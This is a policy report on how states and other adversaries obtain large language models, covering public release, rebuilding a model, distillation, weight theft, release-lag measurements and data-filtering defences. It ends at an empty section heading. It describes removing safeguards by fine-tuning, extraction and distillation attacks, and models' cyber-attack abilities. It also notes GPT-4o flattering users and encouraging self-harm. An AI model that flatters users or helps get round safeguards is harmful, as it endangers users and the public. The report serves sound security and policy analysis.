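# How states and other adversaries could obtain large language models: public release, replication and theft

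## What it takes to have a language model, and who might want one

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, in response to typed requests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers keep their most capable models on their own machines and sell access to them over the internet. They do this partly for commercial reasons and partly because they fear that some customers would use an unguarded model for propaganda, computer intrusion or weapons. A government, criminal gang or rival company that wants its own copy or equivalent can wait until somebody publishes one, train an equivalent from scratch, train a cheaper imitation on the original's answers, or steal the original.

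### From text to a file of numbers

The core of a language model is an artificial neural network, a long series of calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are the model's parameters, usually called weights, and they start out random. During training, the developer's computers run text through the network, compare its prediction of each next word with the word that follows, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions, the network produces fluent text on almost any subject.

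*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists three requirements for a cutting-edge model: data, an algorithm and computing power. The data for GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020, included 410 billion tokens of text from a crawl of the web and 3 billion from Wikipedia, according to *Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021). A token is a word or a piece of one, and four tokens make about three words. The algorithm consists of the network's layout, or architecture, and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. Computing power is often the most expensive item, and a model's capability roughly follows the amount used to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini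 Ultra.

Having a language model also takes skilled people. Much of what they know about getting a better model from the same computing power is never published. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes this know-how as scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and human expertise, and some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation.

After the expensive initial training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of data chosen for a purpose. Fine-tuning costs much less and can teach a model to follow instructions, write in a certain style or refuse certain requests.

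Training a language model produces a file of weights. Whoever runs the model no longer needs the training text or the computers that processed it. RAND gives this as a main reason for guarding the weights before anything else. An outsider who wants to reproduce the weights needs the data, the computing power and the algorithmic improvements used to train the model, whereas one who copies them needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is a far smaller piece of information, many employees know it, and an intruder might infer it from the structure of the weights.

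Copying a model leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. A stolen file gives the thief a working model but little of the know-how that produced it, so a thief who wants a newer model has to steal again or learn to build one.

### The weights, a similar model, or the use of a service

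Developers differ in how much of their models they share with outsiders. Goldstein and colleagues listed twelve leading models as of September 2022 and what each developer made available. Developers gave at least some outsiders the parameters of four models, shared only the outputs of three, and shared nothing from the other five.

Customers receive outputs through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's computers and returns the answers. They never see or download the model. The developer can log every request, bar certain uses and close an account. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, where the developer can monitor that process too. Monitoring costs abusers money, and *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) estimates how much by modelling what a propagandist would spend with a public model,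 with a private model behind an API, and with human writers alone.

Access to a service can be very useful to an adversary even without a copy of the model. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API with prompts modelled on extremist writing. Given a handful of example posts, the model produced more text expressing the same ideology. This required no further training of the model and no technical skill from the user. Screening customers does not fully prevent such misuse. Goldstein and colleagues point out that governments and parties increasingly hire marketing firms to run their influence campaigns, and that these firms would probably pass a developer's checks because they also have legitimate uses for a model.

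When users run the weights on their own hardware, the developer cannot log or filter their use, or close their account. Users can also fine-tune the model. Developers instil refusals largely through further training, so more training can remove them. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) noted in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that people had stripped the safeguards from some published models within days of their release.

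Such work can require few resources when the model is small. For an earlier study of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, McGuffie and Newhouse's centre deliberately rented a machine of the kind a non-state group without a sponsor might afford. Fine-tuning the model on the manifestos of white supremacist killers took 10 to 12 hours. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on posts from the internet forum 4chan and published more than 30,000 machine-written posts there. Goldstein and colleagues cite this as proof that people with few resources can already do such work. Unlike paying customers, holders of a copied file do not receive the developer's later improvements.

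A similar model offers the same freedom as the original weights, since it too runs on the adversary's own machines. The two differ in quality, which matters more for some jobs than for others. Goldstein and colleagues thought that the public models of 2022, though weaker than the best private ones, could perform remarkably well on specific tasks after fine-tuning. In their view, any state and many firms and wealthy individuals could do such fine-tuning, but most private individuals probably could not. A propagandist who needs passable social media posts may therefore have little reason to pursue a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). An intelligence service that wants to find software flaws that weaker models miss has a much stronger reason to pursue one.

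### How large the file is, and what it takes to run it

The size of the file follows from a simple rule:

*storage in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 1,050 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. To run the model at a useful speed, however, the operator has to hold the weights in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised processors on which nearly all large models run. If each accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, seven hold only 987 gigabytes, so the operator needs at least eight, which hold 1,128. That leaves 78 gigabytes for working memory, where the model keeps intermediate results for every conversation in progress. Longer conversations and more simultaneous users require more working memory, so the operator may need more than eight accelerators.

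The number of bytes per parameter is partly a choice. At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes up 2.1 terabytes and needs at least fifteen accelerators. Rounding each parameter to half a byte shrinks the model to 525 gigabytes, which fits on four accelerators, usually with some loss of quality.

Lohn and Musser showed how severe this memory constraint was in 2021. The largest version of GPT-2 already exhausted the memory of Google Colab, an online service that many students and hobbyists use to run such programs. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, far too large for any single processor to hold, so an operator had to split it across several. Tools for doing this were becoming widely available, as Nvidia had published its own and Huawei had promised to do the same.

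Lohn and Musser also worked out what running GPT-3 would cost. The processors cost about $50 an hour and the model takes a twentieth of a second per token, so a text of 90,000 words takes 1.75 hours and costs $87.50, which almost anyone can afford. But writing 1 per cent of the posts on a social network with 850 million posts a day would take about 150 copies of the model running around the clock, at $65 million a year. They concluded that anyone would soon be able to write thousands of messages cheaply, while nations could write billions if they wanted to.

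Prices have since fallen from roughly 70 cents per thousand tokens, based on the 2021 figures, to less than half a cent in RAND's estimate three years later. But part of that drop comes from large services running many customers' requests on the same processors at once, so a gang with one rented server and a few users would not get the full benefit. An adversary therefore needs the weights to use a model at all, and how much it can then use the model depends on its supply of accelerators.

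### Who the adversaries are

The earliest public attempt to rank likely abusers of a language model accompanied GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) sorted malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources, including people with moderate programming ability who might build a web spam tool. It reports few explicit plans for misuse on online forums and no clear sign of large-scale misuse. This was weak evidence about states, which are harder to watch, and the report also mentions that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

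RAND later built a finer scale specifically for the theft of model weights. Its five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, describe the people, time and money behind a single operation, and each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Typical operation | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with general security skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
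| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic effort | One such person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, with attack infrastructure or inside access already in place |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built up over decades |

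The classes mark points on a continuum, and the labels are only examples. A state may well use an OC3 operation against a target it cares little about, and even the most advanced states mount OC5 operations infrequently. OC3 covers a range of actors, including hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The resources of the most capable actors are hard to verify from outside, but RAND cites a remark by the director of the FBI implying that China has a workforce of more than 175,000 hackers, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

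This scale measures the ability to break in, but other abilities matter too. A crime syndicate that stole a terabyte of weights would still have to find the accelerators to run them. A technology company with large data centres and no hackers does not fit naturally on the scale, yet it may be well equipped to train its own model.

In 2021, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study by Ben Buchanan and colleagues of how GPT-3 could serve disinformation campaigns. They judged that deploying an algorithm like GPT-3's was "well within the capacity of foreign governments", especially China's and Russia's. They thought harnessing the computing power to train and run such a system would be harder for those governments, but almost certainly possible.

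Events soon confirmed this, at least for national industries. In October 2021, five months after the study, the Chinese company Inspur announced Yuan 1.0, which took more computation to train than GPT-3, according to figures that Goldstein and colleagues collected. The following June, the Russian company Yandex published a model that had used about three fifths as much computation as GPT-3. Because both developers were companies, their models are evidence that the skills and machines existed in those countries, but not that either government had used such a model for propaganda.

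### Where the list of routes comes from

Writers on the misuse of language models identified the four routes piecemeal. In 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse considered the risk that extremists would misuse OpenAI's API and the risk that somebody would build an unregulated "copycat" of GPT-3 without its safeguards. They considered the copycat the greater risk because they found OpenAI's precautions strong. They did not discuss theft or explain how a copycat would come about, beyond noting that hosting a model of that size took the resources of a large business. The CSET study added its judgement on foreign governments, the actors most likely to build a copycat.

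Goldstein and colleagues discussed publication, rebuilding and theft, though only as a side issue in a work about propaganda. They wrote that propagandists might gain access to a model "legitimately or via theft", and might also invest in building or fine-tuning their own. They expected the gap between public and private models to narrow if more developers published their weights or if a model leaked.

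They were sceptical about copying through the API. They noted that an adversary could in principle steal a model by querying it many times, but such methods were expensive and nobody had shown them to work against the API of a large general-purpose model. This technique, called model extraction, uses a model's answers to work out its actual parameters. A year later, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reported a successful attack on models in commercial service. A second research group had found the same weakness independently, and the affected companies put protections in place before publication. The attack recovered only part of a model, far short of a working copy.

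Distillation requires less than extraction and may yield more. The adversary sends a closed model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to answer in the same way. This produces a similar model without obtaining the original's parameters. Its quality depends on the answers, the model the adversary started from and the computing power available for training. RAND included both extraction and distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights, and most of the experts it consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. By 2026 the US government was treating distillation as a practical problem. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) assessed a White House memorandum on the subject and a bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and judged that both left gaps.

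Distillation needs separate treatment because the defences against the other routes do not stop it. Even if a developer refuses to publish a model, keeps its methods secret and protects the weights from every intruder, an adversary can train an imitation on the answers the developer sells. The adversary is a customer, or someone posing as one, and the developer has to distinguish that adversary from its other customers.

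## Waiting for a public release

The cheapest way to obtain a capable model is to wait for a public release. A capability first appears in a closed model, and some months later the same developer or a rival publishes the weights of a similarly capable model for anyone to download. An adversary that waits doesn't have to pay for training, break into any systems or rely on an account that a developer could close. The disadvantage is the delay, and how much it matters depends on its length and on what defenders do in the meantime.

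### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to use such a delay. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, whose full version has 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million, without the training data. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt to such programs. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects between steps. It published the version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

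During the wait, OpenAI let four research groups examine the full model. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed its output. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects a human and the model working together. Cornell later scored the credibility of each size of model out of ten, and got 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. The scores also suggest that most of the gain in persuasiveness was already available from the 774-million version, released in August.

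At the Middlebury Institute's centre on extremism, McGuffie and Newhouse fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist manifestos. The centre also used fine-tuning to make the model produce propaganda for Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

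Machine-generated text proved hard to detect. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s and did worse on fine-tuned models. Its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 50,000 mistakes per million texts, compared with 100 to 1,000 at the accuracy OpenAI wanted.

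By November OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated actors could rebuild such a model without any release. For most of those nine months the public had only versions a quarter of the full size or smaller, so the finding was weak evidence about the model OpenAI was about to publish.

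In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had rebuilt GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text they had written. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision for a different reason. He said that if the field ever built general human-level AI, it would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and OpenAI was creating one.

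This reply defends the experiment as a precedent but does not answer the point about detection. A better reply is that outsiders could train detectors without the weights, because OpenAI had released a collection of texts from its larger models and a simple detector to build on when it published the 355-million-parameter version in May. But a fixed collection does not cover every way of fine-tuning a model or sampling text from it, and OpenAI found that detection accuracy depended heavily on such choices. In November it said it was publishing the full weights to help with detection, which concedes much of Cohen's case.

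Other observers thought the delay had achieved little. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to be particularly useful, though it might set an example for later projects. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to provide a test case of a full staged release. The staged release delayed adversaries with modest skills by up to nine months, and delayed those who could train a model by less.

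### Measuring the lag

In 2019 one developer set the delay for its own model. Today most of the delay comes from the time that publishers of open-weight models take to catch up with the closed frontier. To measure this release lag, an analyst takes an open-weight model, notes its score on some test, and looks up when a closed model first scored as high:

*release lag = release date of the open-weight model − date a closed model first reached its score*

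yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this rule to an index of general ability compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level in March, so the lag was 3.4 months.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that the leading open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points, similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase may not mean much, because the scores are imprecise. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, Epoch gives a range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap.

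The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in computer intrusion. In July 2026 it estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the models of January to September 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this estimate on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which each model had five attempts. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the second, the model has to attack a simulated network from beginning to end. One such network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months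 older.

UK AISI tested only cyber skills for this estimate, and said that the result can't be used to infer the lag in other skills. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underrated them slightly. It also declined to predict whether open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began.

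Estimates since then differ. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the newest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, as 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo as 177 days behind. About a week earlier, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, had reported a forecast that the Chinese developers' lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six, as the United States restricts their access to rented processors and American companies make their models harder to distil.

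### Why an average can mislead

Even for a single model, GLM-5.2, the measured lag varied with the test. It was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, four months behind on UK AISI's separate cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on UK AISI's simulated network. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6.

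Some of the variation probably arises because models have already seen the questions. The best-known tests are public, and their questions end up in training data, either by design or because a developer did not filter them out. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared nine public tests with eight whose questions are at least partly private. For each test, it set a series of score thresholds and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the others.

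The figure from private tests may be somewhat too high. People who run these tests avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers, so they use other companies' copies of the models, which sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, and questions from two others had passed through developers' services, which could have helped closed models cross the thresholds earlier. The analysis nevertheless speculates that the lag on real work is even longer, since developers of closed models have more customers to learn from and less need to score well on tests.

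CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) offers a check on the same problem because it includes a programming test, among others, that CAISI wrote and has not published. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
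| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Writing exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public programming test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Exposure to public test questions cannot explain the whole pattern, because the exploit test is also public and GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 on it. All strong models score close to the maximum on the easier tests, which hides differences that appear on harder ones.

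Jack Clark, who defended GPT-2's staged release before moving to Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that open-weight models can be superficially quite strong but sometimes fail to generalise to new problems. Anthropic sells closed models, and Clark presents this as an impression shared in the industry, but it fits UK AISI's results, where the lag was longer on the extended attack than on the separate tasks. UK AISI adds that it cannot tell whether a stalled attack reflects weak cyber skills or weak planning over many steps.

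Skills outside computing have their own lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at about seven months for judging from photographs how far someone has got with assembling IKEA furniture.

Another difficulty is that the lag is usually counted back from today's open-weight models, which gives the age of the capability that anyone can now download. Defenders usually want to know how long it will take for an open-weight model to match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it happens. When a closed model makes a large jump, the usual figure does not change until an open-weight model catches up. In June, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind a model of the same level, but it scored 51 on the same index where the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. By late November, the gap between the best closed model and the best Chinese one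 was 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware, although some of the increase came from changes Artificial Analysis had made to its tests.

Sources also disagree on the trend. UK AISI found that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and July 2026, while the LessWrong analysis found that the general lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. An adversary who wanted a model for practical work would therefore have gained more from the 2026 releases, even if R1 measured closer to the frontier of its day.

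### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The research firm RedMonk found it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 less than three months before Kimi K3's launch. Kimi K3 ranked only tenth on another index, which tests AI agents on practical work.

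Four days before the promised date, UK AISI and CAISI published an independent assessment of its cyber skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and tests whether it can turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is running any code the attacker chooses on the target, which the American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

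In the second test, "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times out of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, raises no alarms and was deliberately built with a path to the goal, so success there does not show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

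For somebody choosing between models, Kimi K3 is more attractive than these scores suggest. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks even before its weights were public. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have its odd mix of strong general skills and weak cyber skills because it was distilled from Claude, whose filters would have kept advanced attack techniques out of its answers.

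Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. The public assessment had given defenders four days' notice.

### Releases that nobody planned

Sometimes the wait ends early because somebody with access to the weights posts them online. The best-known case is LLaMA, a near-frontier model that Meta developed in 2023 and shared with researchers on request. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight theft, said that Meta gave the weights to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and meant to publish them eventually. As far as he knew, one recipient put them online.

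A second language model leaked in 2024. The French company Mistral published its smaller models and sold access to its larger ones, but it had given some clients copies of a model called Miqu, which was similar to its paid Mistral Medium. An employee of one client uploaded Miqu anonymously to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive called the employee overenthusiastic and publicly suggested that the upload might credit the company.

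Stability AI had a similar experience with Stable Diffusion, an image model. It planned to offer the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In all three cases outsiders already held copies or the developer intended to publish anyway. For that reason, Nevo did not regard the two language-model leaks as serious tests of security. They reveal little about how well a developer can protect weights that it guards closely, but they are good evidence that a staged release is fragile once outsiders have copies. A developer that gives its partners the weights relies on every person at every partner not to leak them.

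### What the waiting actor goes without

An adversary that waits for a public release most obviously misses the newest capabilities. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August 2026, that model is level with the closed models of January or February, before the jumps in April. Nevo thinks this matters to a state that wants an economic lead over its rivals, but not to someone who wants to do one terrible thing and needs only a model good enough to do it.

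A capability that is months old can still be enough to cause serious harm. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. UK AISI describes the lag behind the best closed models as preparation time, when defenders with access to those models can find and repair flaws. That time is useful only if the repairs reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws.

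Those who wait for a public release also have no say over its date. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but planned to hold back its weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for safety tests with selected security companies. The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The delay lasted eleven days, compared with nine months for GPT-2's staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, so eleven days allows little more than a check of the safeguards.

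The publisher can also take much longer or change its mind. RedMonk finds that the gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown overall, and that commercial reasons increasingly explain it. Meta published Llama 2 on the day it announced it, waited 96 days to publish Llama 3.1, and has since kept its Muse Spark model closed. Nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 come from China, so an adversary who waits depends on the plans of a few companies there. Z.ai has already delayed its releases because it didn't have enough processors, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

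Finally, an adversary that downloads a model for free still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes. Holding it requires at least 20 accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each, and 20 would leave almost no working memory. RedMonk considers it unrealistic to run Kimi K3 on one's own premises. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would fit on three such accelerators at the same precision.

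Renting avoids much of this. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented cloud processors. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus. But a renter leaves a payment trail and deals with a company that can end the contract. Someone who wants to avoid that and has only a good home computer must wait longer for a model small enough to run on it. In August 2025, Epoch found that such models matched the frontier within a year.

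## Making a public release later or safer

Once weights are public, the publisher can neither recall them nor monitor their use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. Outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o, a closed model, flatter its users and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

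A publisher can release filters for requests and answers along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filters out. The publisher therefore has to build protection into the weights or delay the release while others prepare for it.

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo even such built-in protection, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In a November 2026 report published with the House's China committee, the US House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing power. The value of each defence depends on how much it adds to that cost and which adversaries could still afford it.

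### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model acquires most of its knowledge during initial training, and later fine-tuning mainly changes how it uses that knowledge. A model that refuses questions about pathogens may therefore still contain the answers. If the initial training text never covered the subject, an adversary has to train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and UK AISI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They gave one model all the text and removed documents related to biological weapons for the others. To find these documents, they had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such subjects, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of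 the terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, between 8 and 9.5 per cent of the total. In the last phase of training, a gentler version used a second program to pick out harmless documents among those flagged and put them back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

To avoid working with dangerous information, the researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts. This test is easy to game. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores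 on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. This took about 10,000 steps, or adjustments of the weights. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the initial training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. The attack ended after two passes through the available text, so the experiment does not show how much more training the models could have withstood.

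For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, one of the best earlier safeguards, to some of the models. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal calculations whenever a harmful subject comes up. The two defences had different weaknesses.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text about the removed subject | Resists for about 10,000 steps | Gives way at least ten times sooner |
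| Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text | Resists | Gives way quickly |
| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Fails | Fails |

A model with both defences resisted several attacks better, but not the last one in the table. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the right passage hardly needs the model, because they can read it themselves. This argument is persuasive for single facts, but less so for tasks that require combining many papers, where a model could save a novice a lot of work even if it had learned nothing about the subject beforehand.

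They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. One attack took about 17 hours on two accelerators, which comes to $170 at $5 per accelerator-hour. They place more hope in the scarcity of good training text. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This scarcity would mostly stop individuals and small groups, since a state weapons programme already employs such experts. Only one capable actor has to do the work, because it can then publish the altered weights for everyone else.

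The models in the study were also small and weak. The researchers stopped training them soon after the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio. Their attacks set only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

Some later work suggests that filtering may be more effective in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens, because filters that discard whole documents also discard useful text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), this filtering reduced ability on the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. But Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the number in GLM-5.3.

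Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found filtering had been ineffective in gpt-oss, a widely used model. This result is less encouraging than EleutherAI's, and it is hard to tell why the two differ because developers seldom disclose how much text they removed or how they chose it.

How well filtering works seems to depend heavily on what is being filtered out. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best on whole fields of science or engineering, works poorly on narrow scientific topics, and does little against general tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency from almost anything. Developers of biological models, which work with genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary text,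 already rely on filtering. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Researchers have only begun to test how well this protection survives fine-tuning.

Computer intrusion is much harder to prevent by filtering training data. Attackers and defenders need the same knowledge of how software fails, an overlap that Casper and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. A company that wants programmers to use its model also cannot easily leave programming out of the training data. Filtering is therefore most promising against biological misuse, but the open-weight models of 2026 have caused the most alarm because of their skill at hacking.

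### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

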